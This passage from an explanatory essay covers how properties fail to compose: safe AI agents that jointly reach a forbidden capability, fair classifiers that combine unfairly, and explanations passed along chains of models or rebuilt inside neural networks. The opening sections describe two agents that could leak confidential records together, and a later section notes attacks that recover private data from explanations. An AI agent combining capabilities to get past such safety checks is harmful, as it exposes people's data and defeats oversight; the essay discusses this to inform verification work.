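Any two columns contain all four combinations of old and new. But each test includes either zero or two new versions, so these tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three components are new. As in the three-bit example, a tester who has covered every pair may know nothing about an effect that depends on all three. Covering every triple would catch this fault but require more tests.

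### Safe agents that are unsafe together

Joint effects also limit what safety checks on separate components can show. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents a theorem about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Each agent starts with some capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities lead to others. An agent is safe if it cannot reach any forbidden capability through the rules. The theorem states that two agents that are each safe may be unsafe when they combine their capabilities.

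The proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and the forbidden $f$, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. If $\text{cl}(A)$ is the set of everything reachable from the set $A$, then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

For example, one agent may be able to read confidential customer records but not send anything out, while another can email anybody but can't read the records. Together they can leak the records.

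A graph of pairwise links misses this because an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough for the second. With an arrow from $u_1$ to $f$, a harmless agent is marked as dangerous. With no arrow to $f$, a dangerous pair is marked as safe. In any such graph, if two agents can reach a capability together, at least one of them can reach it alone. Spera instead uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several nodes. He acknowledges that an ordinary graph can represent the rule with an extra node for "has both $u_1$ and $u_2$", but that node would stand for a condition, not a capability of the system, and somebody would have to know about the combination to add it.

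Logicians and computer scientists knew the effect from older formalisms, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers gain access by combining permissions. Spera doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, but he adapts it to AI agents and adds a method of checking them. Checking a proposed team of agents is quick, given a complete list of the smallest dangerous combinations. However, finding those combinations is computationally hard in general, and the list can only be as good as the rules that someone has written down.

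He also measured how often a step in a task needs several earlier results together. Of 900 records of AI agents using tools, drawn from two public collections, 42.6 percent contained at least one such step. The figure depends on an automatic rule for part of the data, a single team processed both collections, and checks on two further collections were still pending. Joint requirements therefore appear common, but the figure does not measure how many of them are dangerous. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, Minerva CQ, and its methods are the subject of a provisional patent. None of this affects the three-node proof, which a reader can check in a minute. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that can each be proved safe may behave unsafely as a group.

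### Fair classifiers that are unfair together

Cynthia Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, had proved similar results about fairness. They use a definition called individual fairness, on which people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of a positive decision. If $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the chances of two people $u$ and $v$, and $D(u,v)$ measures how different they are for the task, a fair classifier satisfies

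$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v).$$

One of their theorems concerns competing decisions. Suppose a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser bid for a single space on a web page. Ursula and Victor are equally qualified for the job, so $D(u,v)=0$ for that task, and the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. The household goods advertiser has good reason to think that Ursula is more likely to buy, so it bids for her 80 percent of the time and for Victor 20 percent, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. Ursula sees the job advertisement with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and Victor with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Each advertiser is fair by the measure for its own task, but the combined system is unfair to Ursula. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures, whatever the rule for deciding between bids, some pair of fair classifiers produces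 an unfair combined system.

Fair decisions can combine into an unfair outcome even without competition. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.1 in their qualifications for university, and each of two colleges independently admits the weaker one with probability 0.2 and the stronger one with probability 0.3. Each college is fair because its admission probabilities differ by no more than the applicants' qualifications do. But the chance of at least one offer is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ for the weaker applicant and $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ for the stronger one, and this gap of 0.15 is larger than the difference in their qualifications.

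Group fairness measures have a related problem. In an example by Dwork and Ilvento, every member of group B has a 75 percent chance of a positive decision, while half of group A is certain of one and the other half has a 50 percent chance. Both groups average 75 percent. After two independent tries, the average chance of at least one positive decision is 0.9375 for group B and 0.875 for group A. Dwork and Ilvento regard this case as partly a technicality, because the second try brings individuals' chances closer together and moves none further apart.

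Another of their examples shows why the owner of a component may be unable to repair the unfairness. A job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement and raises its bids for women. A household advertiser that wants to reach new mothers still outbids it for them. The job advertisement now reaches men and women equally overall because more women without children see it, but mothers still don't. The job advertiser may have no data on who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to collect any.

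Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of separate components support neither a favourable nor an unfavourable verdict on the whole, because unfair components can also combine into a fair system. But they also give conditions under which fairness carries over. The advertising platform can pick one of the advertisers at random before either bids and then apply only that advertiser's classifier. This keeps the result fair, although it reduces the total number of advertisements people see. For the colleges, fairness survives if each college gives every applicant at least an even chance. Let $r$ and $s$ be an applicant's chances of rejection by the two colleges. The difference between two applicants' chances of a double rejection is

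$$r_u s_u - r_v s_v = r_u(s_u - s_v) + s_v(r_u - r_v).$$

Each rejection chance is at most one half, and each of the two differences in brackets is at most $D(u,v)$, so the total is at most $D(u,v)$. Engineers who write contracts between components look for conditions of this kind.

### Parts plus wiring

A reductionist can accept all these examples. In each, anyone who knows exactly how every component behaves and how the components are connected can work out what the system will do. The calculation for Ursula and Victor used only the two advertisers' probabilities and the rule for deciding between bids. "Safe" and "fair" are summaries of a component's behaviour that leave out details the calculation needs. Likewise, complete descriptions of the four firms' steps in the hiring tool, put together in order, determine the function $f_3$ from application to recommendation.

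This reply depends on knowing how the parts are connected as well as how each one behaves. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the connections change. They gave 5,760 invented credit applications to four agents with fixed instructions, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The agents judged each application in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 orders. With the smallest model, a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, approval rates ranged from 67 percent to more than 95 percent depending on the order, and were lowest when the risk manager went first.

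The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere gives the spread for small models as 59 percentage points and the spread for large models as both 14 and 21. The models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and the applications are synthetic. Bajaj and colleagues also argue that the arrangement of agents determines safety and the choice of model does not, but both mattered in their own results. When the agents voted separately and a judge combined the votes, the small model approved about 98 percent of applications, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still distinguished between good and bad credit.

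The reply also requires a closed system, one that nothing outside the description affects. The hiring tool is open, because applicants learn which layouts do well and change their CVs, and suppliers release new versions. A complete account of the four components may therefore be out of date within days.

Even when a system is closed and its parts are completely described, someone still has to work out how the whole behaves. Simon wrote that an "in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist", because inferring the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction may be far from trivial. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that asks a computer to run a program $p$ and, if $p$ ever finishes, runs a dangerous program $q$. Two lines describe this agent completely. But it is unsafe exactly when $p$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method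 can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish.

Real computers have limited memory and time, which makes the question answerable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for answering it, even with the agent's full description. Their results rule out a method that works for every agent, but they don't prevent an engineer from establishing that a particular simple agent is safe.

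### What it costs to explain a vote

The difficulty begins with a much simpler way of combining components, the ensemble, in which a set of models vote on each decision. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees. Suppose three rules judge a job applicant on three yes-or-no features: a relevant degree, five years' experience and a reference. Each rule checks a different feature and votes to interview if the applicant has it. An applicant with a degree and experience but no reference has the input $(1,1,0)$, and the vote is two to one for an interview.

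One exact form of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the others take. For each rule, its own feature is a sufficient reason, and that explains the rule completely. No single feature is a sufficient reason for the vote, however:

| Features held fixed | Worst case for the others | Votes to interview | Decision stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
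| Degree = 1 | No experience, no reference | 1 of 3 | No |
| Experience = 1 | No degree, no reference | 1 of 3 | No |
| Reference = 0 | No degree, no experience | 0 of 3 | No |
| Degree = 1, experience = 1 | No reference | 2 of 3 | Yes |

In this case the explanation of the whole is easy to assemble from those of the parts. Combining the sufficient reasons of the two winning rules gives degree and experience. For a majority vote, this method always gives a sufficient reason for the outcome, because fixing those features fixes enough votes to win. But the combined reason may include features that make no difference. Suppose one rule votes to interview applicants with a degree, another those with experience, and a third those without experience. For an applicant with a degree and experience, the combined reason again includes both features. The two experience rules always cancel out, though,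 so the degree alone decides the vote. Seeing this requires looking at the two experience rules together.

Finding such cancellations becomes computationally demanding. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the computation needed to explain single models and ensembles. For one linear model, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, it is easy to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. The checker gives each remaining feature its least favourable value and sees whether the decision changes. For one decision tree, the checker looks at the end points that are still reachable. Both checks take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

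For an ensemble of either kind, the same check is coNP-complete. One counterexample shows that the features don't suffice, but confirming that none exists may require a search that grows exponentially with the number of features. The problem remains hard even when the voting models have a fixed small size.

Bassan and colleagues show that two linear models are enough to make the check intractable, by turning a well-known hard problem, subset sum, into a question about two such models. Suppose that a system accepts an applicant only if both models vote yes, and that four features are worth 4, 7, 12 and 18 points. One model votes yes when an applicant's total is at least 25, and the other when it is at most 25, so the system accepts only applicants with exactly 25 points. To find out whether it ever accepts anyone, the checker must determine whether some of the numbers add up to 25, as 7 and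 18 do. With forty features there are about a trillion combinations, and with large, precise weights nobody knows a method that reliably avoids an exponential search. The checker can no longer test each feature separately, because the worst case for one model may be the best case for the other.

Decision trees are different because each tree sorts applicants into a limited number of end points, so a checker can go through every combination of one end point from each tree. Three trees of 50 end points have 125,000 combinations, which a computer can check immediately. With a hundred such trees, the number of combinations has about 170 digits. The check takes polynomial time as long as the number of trees stays fixed. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who need explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones.

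These results concern the worst case and an exact form of explanation, so a checker may often get an answer quickly for a particular ensemble. Combining models also does not always make the check harder. For neural networks, the check is coNP-complete even for one model, and an ensemble is no harder in this sense because an engineer can rewrite it as one larger network. If the hiring tool's scoring model is a neural network, its owner may be unable to provide a guaranteed explanation of this kind even for that model alone. Suppliers commonly offer attributions instead, which a downstream firm can try to combine along the chain.

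## Passing explanations along a chain of models

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a low credit score it bought from another company. In explaining its own model, the bank can truthfully say only that the score was low, which doesn't help much if the applicant doesn't know what went into the score. The score company knows what went into it but not how the bank used it. Both firms can express their explanations as numbers, so researchers have looked for arithmetic rules that combine the two into a single explanation of how the applicant's own data led to the bank's decision.

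### Attributions and Shapley values

An attribution always compares one case with another. Suppose the bank's model gives 90 points to an applicant with a steady job and a long credit history, and 30 points to a reference applicant with neither. The attributions have to split the 60 extra points between the job and the history. The model gives 50 points to an applicant with only the job and 40 to one with only the history. If the job is added first, it contributes 20 points and the history then contributes 40. If the history is added first, it contributes 10 and the job then contributes 50. Neither order is more justified than the other, and averaging over both gives 35 points for the job and 25 for the history.

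Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of averaging in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. If $v(S)$ is what a group of players $S$ can achieve, then in a game with $m$ players the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{P}\big[v(S_P \cup \{i\}) - v(S_P)\big],$$

where $P$ runs over all the orders in which the players can join and $S_P$ is the set of players who joined before $i$. The values always add up to the difference between what everybody achieves together and what nobody achieves, a property that game theorists call efficiency. A player who never changes the total gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount as each other get equal values. In a game whose totals are the sums of those in two other games, each player gets the sum of their values in the two. Shapley's formula is the only one with all four properties.

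When the formula explains a model, the players are the input features, and a feature "joins" when its value switches from that of a reference case, the baseline, to that of the person in question. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether people will die within 15 years. When they compared an older man with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the prediction. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are correct, but they differ because each compares him with a different group. Chen and colleagues also show that the right way to use many baselines is to explain the prediction against each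 one separately and average the results.

Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the formula needs the model's output for every combination of features, and 22 features have about 4.2 million combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compared the popular SHAP package with exact values on six datasets and found that it ranked the features correctly in only 3.53 percent of cases. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that one standard sampling method gives exact values from a single ordering of the features and its reverse, provided that no effect depends on more than two features at once.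 A firm that receives attributions from a supplier usually can't tell whether the supplier's model meets that condition.

### Handing credit back up the chain

Chen and colleagues designed a method called Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP, for chains in which each model belongs to a separate institution. Its forerunner, Deep SHAP, appeared in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and combined Shapley values for the small parts of one neural network into values for the whole network. G-DeepSHAP extends the idea to chains that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models. In the loan example, the firms would take these steps:

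| Step | Who | What it computes | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | How much each of its inputs, including the bought-in score, moved its output | The score's attribution, to the score company |
| 2 | Score company | How much each of its own features moved the score, rescaled to the bank's output | The rescaled attributions, to the bank |
| 3 | Bank | A single list of attributions for its own features and the score company's | The explanation, to the applicant |

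The rescaling works as follows for one applicant and one baseline. Let $\Delta s$ be the difference between their scores, $\phi_j$ the part of that difference that the score company attributes to feature $j$, and $c$ the credit that the bank gives to the score as a whole. Feature $j$ then receives

$$\psi_j = \phi_j \cdot \frac{c}{\Delta s}.$$

Suppose the applicant scores 640 and the baseline 700, and the score company attributes 45 of the 60 missing points to late payments and 15 to a short credit history. If the bank calculates that the low score reduced the chance of approval by 12 percentage points, the rule assigns 9 of the 12 to late payments and 3 to the short history. If the two scores are equal, the rule sets both shares to zero. In a longer chain, each firm repeats the step with the amount it receives from the firm that uses its output.

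Because the score company's attributions add up to $\Delta s$, the rescaled ones add up to $c$. The attributions for the whole chain therefore add up to the difference between the bank's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. The 2021 version of *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proves that if all the models are linear, these attributions are exactly the Shapley values of the whole chain. Otherwise, they are approximations.

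The firms have to cooperate more closely than the table suggests. They must all use the same baselines, so each firm needs data on the same reference people. The rule also handles one baseline at a time and averages the results afterwards, so with 100 reference people, the bank has to send the score company 100 numbers for every applicant.

Firms don't have to show each other their models, but the attributions they share can still reveal part of a model. If the score is a weighted sum, the attribution for a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. A bank that knows how many late payments the applicant and the baseline have can divide the attribution by that difference to get the score company's weight. Somebody who knows the weight can work out the applicant's number of late payments. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through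 explanations, describes experiments by Luo and colleagues on prediction services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submitted invented inputs to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then reconstructed another user's private data from that user's explanation. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models. The review also describes a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values for a linear regression can reveal the input without error. Before joining such a scheme, a score company therefore has to consider what the bank could do with several thousand sets of attributions.

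### The consumer-credit test

Chen and colleagues tested the method on data about real homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the value of a house. The aim was to predict whether each would repay within two years. The researchers removed one feature, an outside company's risk estimate, because nobody could see how that company had produced it. They divided the remaining 22 among three simulated institutions:

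| Simulated firm | Model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-score company | Boosted decision trees | 3 features, such as months since the oldest account opened |
| Credit-score company | Neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 9 features, such as months since the latest missed payment |
| Bank | Boosted decision trees | The other 10 features and both scores |

The complete chain reached an AUC of 0.681, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers explained the predictions for 1,000 people against 100 baselines and compared G-DeepSHAP with LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, three established methods that need access to every model in the chain.

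The researchers tested the explanations by replacing the five most important features, according to each explanation, with average values and measuring how far the prediction moved. A better explanation should produce a larger change. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best of the three methods and much better than LIME. It was also several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME because it doesn't have to run the whole chain on thousands of altered inputs.

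The propagated explanations also contained information that the bank's own explanation lacked. The bank's model relied heavily on the fraud score and the credit score. Tracing these scores back to their inputs showed that the fraud score favoured people whose oldest account was many months old, and that the credit score favoured people with few months since their latest missed payment. A lender would expect the credit score to do the opposite. This may come from the way the dataset codes people who have never missed a payment, but a bank that saw only the finished score would have had no reason to investigate.

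One research team built all three models and could run the whole chain, so the experiment doesn't show that real firms would agree on baselines or exchange the numbers. Removing five features tests whether an explanation finds the important ones, but an explanation can pass while giving each of them the wrong share. Chen and colleagues warn that the method lacks some guarantees that exact methods have. For example, two chains that always give the same output may receive different attributions. They recommend it mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting scientific questions, and say that exact methods or simpler models may suit high-stakes decisions better. They add that neither may be feasible when the models belong to different companies, as in their main example, lending, which is itself a high-stakes decision.

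### Exact parts and a wrong whole

The approximation can go wrong even in a chain of two models. Suppose a score company computes $s = 2a + b$ from two features that are each 0 or 1, and a bank approves a loan (output 1) if $s$ is at least 2 and refuses it (output 0) otherwise. The applicant has $a = b = 1$ and the baseline has $a = b = 0$.

The score company's explanation is exact. The score rose from 0 to 3, and $a$ contributed 2 of the points and $b$ contributed 1. The bank's explanation is exact too, because the score is its only input and deserves all the credit for the change from refusal to approval. The rescaling rule then gives

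$$\psi_a = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \psi_b = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Someone who can run the whole chain gets a different result. With $a$ alone the score is 2 and the bank approves, while with $b$ alone the score is 1 and the bank refuses. Whichever input is added first, adding $a$ causes the approval and adding $b$ changes nothing, so the Shapley values for the whole chain are 1 and 0. If $b$ were a protected characteristic, the propagated explanation would wrongly attribute a third of the bank's decision to it.

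Neither firm made a mistake. The score company knows how $a$ and $b$ move the score and the bank knows where its threshold lies, but the single number that the bank passes up the chain does not include the threshold. As a result, the bank can change its rule without any change in the propagated explanation:

| Bank approves if | With $a$ alone | With $b$ alone | Shapley values of the whole, $a$ and $b$ | Propagated values, $a$ and $b$ |
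|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s \ge 1$ | Approved | Approved | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| $s \ge 2$ | Approved | Refused | 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| $s \ge 3$ | Refused | Refused | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |

Using several baselines reduces the error here but doesn't remove it. If the four possible pairs of feature values are equally weighted baselines and the threshold is 2, the propagated values are 5/12 and 1/12, while the exact ones are 1/2 and 0. The improvement comes from comparisons with people whose scores are closer to the threshold. The bank could eliminate the error by telling the score company what it would decide at each possible score, but that would disclose its model.

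### Errors that grow with the length of the chain

In practice the parts are rarely exact. Hopkins and colleagues, whose work on AI supply chains supplied the example of the hiring tool, studied what happens when each firm's explanation contains a small random error. They used local linear explanations, the kind that LIME produces. The method nudges an input in many random directions, each time by no more than a small radius $\delta$, and records the resulting change in the model's output, $\Delta g$. If a nudge changes feature $j$ by $\delta u_j$, the method looks for one weight $w_j$ per feature that makes the average over all the nudges of

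$$\Big(\Delta g - \sum_j w_j u_j\Big)^2$$

as small as possible.

For a smooth model and a small radius, these weights, divided by $\delta$, are close to the model's slopes, which show how fast the output changes with each input. Slopes combine by the chain rule of calculus. If a score rises by 2 points for each unit of $a$, and the chance of approval rises by 0.05 for each point of score, the chance rises by 0.1 for each unit of $a$. A downstream firm can therefore multiply its own slopes by those its supplier sends. The rule doesn't help with the bank in the small example, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

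Their theorem concerns a straight chain of $d$ models, in which model $d$ is the furthest upstream and model 1 makes the final decision. It assumes that

- the models are smooth and differentiable near the inputs of interest,
- each firm's explanation equals the true one plus random errors that average zero, have variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent of everything upstream,
- the errors that accumulate along the chain also average zero, and
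- constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ limit the squared size of the slopes, $C_1$ for each single model and $C_2$ for the chain up to each point.

Write $\varepsilon_i$ for the expected squared distance between the composed explanation at model $i$ and the true slopes of the chain up to that point. As the radius shrinks towards zero,

$$\varepsilon_1 \le C_3^{\,d-1}\,\varepsilon_d + C_4\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,\tau-1},$$

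with $C_3 = C_1 + n\sigma^2$ and $C_4 = C_2\, n\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of values each model passes to the next. The part with $\varepsilon_d$ is the original upstream error, which every further model multiplies by up to $C_3$. The sum contains the fresh errors that the firms add on the way, which later models also multiply.

How serious this is depends on $C_3$. At 1.5, the upstream error in a chain of five models may grow by a factor of $1.5^4$, or about 5, and the fresh errors add up to about 8 times $C_4$. In a chain of ten models, the upstream error may grow by a factor of about 38. If $C_3$ is below 1, the upstream error shrinks at every stage and the total stays limited however long the chain is. These figures are for squared distances, so a factor of 5 slightly more than doubles the typical distance.

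$C_3$ also combines two effects. A large $C_1$ means that the models may amplify changes in their inputs. Amplification can increase the error, but it can also increase the true slopes, so the error need not grow relative to them. The other part, $n\sigma^2$, comes from the errors alone. Suppose no model amplifies changes, so $C_1 = 1$, each model passes on 12 values, and a typical error in a slope is 0.2. Then $C_3 = 1 + 12 \times 0.04 = 1.48$, and the error grows almost as fast as in the calculation above.

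Hopkins and colleagues say that the bound is tight and construct a case that reaches it. The slopes they choose are consistent only if $C_1 = 1$, meaning that the models pass changes on at full strength. For other values of $C_1$, the theorem still gives an upper limit, but a real chain may stay well below it.

A simpler example of theirs shows why errors accumulate. Each model in a chain passes on its inputs unchanged, so every input is equally important. If each firm overstates the slope for one input by 10 percent and understates it for another by 10 percent, then after five firms the first seems $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$ times as important as it is and the second only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ times. In the composed explanation, the first input therefore appears about 2.7 times as important as the second. Random errors would often partly cancel, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected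 distortion still grows with the length of the chain.

### Longer routes to a different decision

They also simulated branching chains. Each model at a given level had the same number of parents, so the final model was the root of a tree whose depth and width the researchers could vary. If every model had three parents, for example, the three levels above the final model contained 39 others. Each model was a small neural network that received the original 12 features and its parents' outputs. The researchers trained the networks on artificial data and used LIME to explain the decisions for 100 inputs in each of 50 trials, with 50 or 100 altered inputs per explanation.

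For each input, they compared the composed explanation with an end-to-end one using three measures. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, fell as the trees became deeper or wider. The mean squared difference between the explanations rose for the median input and for the inputs with the largest differences, but seemed to fall for the inputs with the smallest differences, where the values were tiny throughout.

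The remaining measure concerns recourse, or what a person can do to get a different decision. An explanation gives a direction for change, such as fewer late payments and a longer history, and the researchers calculated how far somebody would have to move in that direction before the decision changed. The recourse error is this distance for the composed explanation minus the distance for the end-to-end one. The error grew with depth and width, and people following composed explanations consistently had to move farther.

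If the system is roughly linear near the applicant, the shortest route follows its slopes, and a route in another direction is longer by a factor of one divided by the cosine similarity between the two directions. At a similarity of 0.8, the applicant has to change a quarter more than necessary, and at 0.5, twice as much as necessary. At zero, no amount of change in that direction is enough. The researchers capped the recourse error at 1,000 because such cases would otherwise have dominated the averages.

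The direction of these results is believable because the theorem predicts much of it, but their size is weak evidence about real products. The networks were tiny, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the training conditions are not necessarily realistic. They reply that they were testing the explanations, not the models' predictions, and that even untrained networks would have served. That is partly fair, but a trained model may react more smoothly or more abruptly than an untrained one, and the accuracy of a linear explanation depends on how smoothly the model reacts. The end-to-end explanations used as the standard of comparison were also LIME estimates, made from as few as 50 altered inputs, so part of the measured difference may be error in those estimates.

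The simulation and the small example with $a$ and $b$ show different faults. The theorem assumes smooth models and very small changes, so the chain rule would be exact if every firm reported its slopes perfectly. In the small example, every firm did report perfectly, and the result was still wrong. Better estimates by each firm would reduce the fault in the simulation but not the one in the small example.

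### Shorter chains, better reports and access to the whole

Hopkins and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a law requiring explanations must either limit how deep and wide the supply chain may be or demand more accurate explanations from upstream firms as the chain grows. In the example with 12 values, halving the typical error from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers $C_3$ from 1.48 to 1.12, and over five models the upstream error grows by a factor of at most 1.6 instead of 4.8. With ordinary random sampling, halving an error takes about four times as many queries, and each firm would have to pay for these although the benefit goes to a customer several steps away. Regulators could not yet enforce such accuracy requirements, because there are few or no standards for explanations that cross organisational boundaries, as Hopkins and colleagues point out in their stakeholder analysis. They also ask whether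 the last model's explanation might be enough on its own, which in the loan example would mean telling the applicant only that the score was low.

End-to-end access removes both faults, and some recent work assumes it. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) deals with banks that forecast loan losses using separate models for the chance of default, the share of the loan lost in a default, and early repayment. When a forecast turns out wrong, the method treats the models as players in Shapley's game. It starts from the actual values, replaces them with one model's estimates at a time, and recalculates the whole loss. Suppose that 2 percent of borrowers defaulted and the bank lost 40 percent of each of those loans, while the models had predicted 4 percent and 50 percent. The actual loss was 0.8 percent of lending and the forecast was 2 percent. Averaged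 over both orders of replacement, the default model accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 points and the loss model for 0.3. Three models need only eight calculations, so the exact answer takes little computation. However, the method identifies only which model to repair, not which facts about a borrower mattered, and it requires someone who can run the complete calculation.

Some researchers doubt that the average should include every order. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), which concerns how to pay people who contribute data to an AI system, points out that Shapley's formula measures contributions in situations that never arise in a staged process. For instance, it would credit data for the second stage of training with what that data could do before the first stage had happened. The paper proposes a variant that follows the order of production. The same objection applies to chains of models whenever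 the formula evaluates one component without another component that it always needs.

For an individual applicant, checking an explanation takes much less work than building one end to end. Before the bank advises somebody to pay off a credit card, it can ask the score company to recalculate the score as if they had, and then run its own model on the result. Neither firm has to disclose its model, and a single run shows whether the advice would have changed the decision. In the small example, two extra runs, one with only $a$ and one with only $b$, are enough to show that $b$ should receive no attribution. With 22 features, the firms could not test every combination, but they could test the few changes they intend to recommend.

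## Testing combined explanations inside one neural network

A research team that has all the weights of a neural network can compare a combined explanation with the real system at every step, which the firms in a supply chain can rarely do. The team can run the network on any input, read every intermediate value, replace one part with a proposed explanation of it, and see whether the output changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every operation in such a network and still do not understand it. Since no information is missing because of trade secrets or lost documents, a combined explanation can fail only because of the explanations themselves or the way they combine.

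### Rewriting a block as a few features

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by passing a list of numbers for each position in the text through a series of layers. In most layers, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block transforms the numbers at each position separately. The neurons in feed-forward blocks are hard to explain one at a time because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

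A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to reproduce a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They call each direction a feature and try to name it by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same design but learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers compared 50 features of each kind and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

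Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. If $a^k$ lists the feature activities at layer $k$, nearly all of them zero, the reconstructed output of block $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k},$$

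where the matrix $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds what each feature at layer $k$ adds to block $\ell$. Training pushes $\hat{y}^\ell$ towards the real output $y^\ell$ and penalises having many active features. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. About 88 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time, 30 million features left an error of 21.7 percent.

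### Replacing every block at once

The team then built a replacement model, in which the transcoder's reconstructions replace all the feed-forward blocks while attention runs as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

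Errors of around a tenth in each block can do this much damage because they accumulate. The researchers trained the transcoder on activity from the original network, but in the replacement model each later block receives activity that earlier reconstructions have distorted. As in the chains of firms that Hopkins and colleagues studied, the total error depends on whether later steps dampen or amplify earlier errors. If each of 17 blocks adds an error of 1 unit in the same direction, the total is about 5 units when every block shrinks the existing error by a fifth, and about 106 when every block enlarges it by a fifth.

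Replacement works better in some settings than in others. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward blocks of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. The new images kept the original composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process studied, a much narrower range than the varied text in the Anthropic test.

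More accurate copies of the blocks do not always make a better replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested a simple alternative to transcoders that keeps only a block's most active neurons and adjusts the result with one learned linear map. This method reproduced the block's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler method, because they trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions.

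All these tests replace a block with a mathematical object, which people usually understand through a short description in words. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested the descriptions themselves. A language model used each feature's written explanation to predict how active the feature would be, and the researchers put these predictions into the network in place of the real activities. When they did this for every feature in the transcoder, the network predicted text about as badly as a version trained on only 10 to 15 percent of the data. Setting the block's output to zero had a similar effect, so the written explanations contributed almost nothing, although many of them may have sounded reasonable individually.

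### Error nodes

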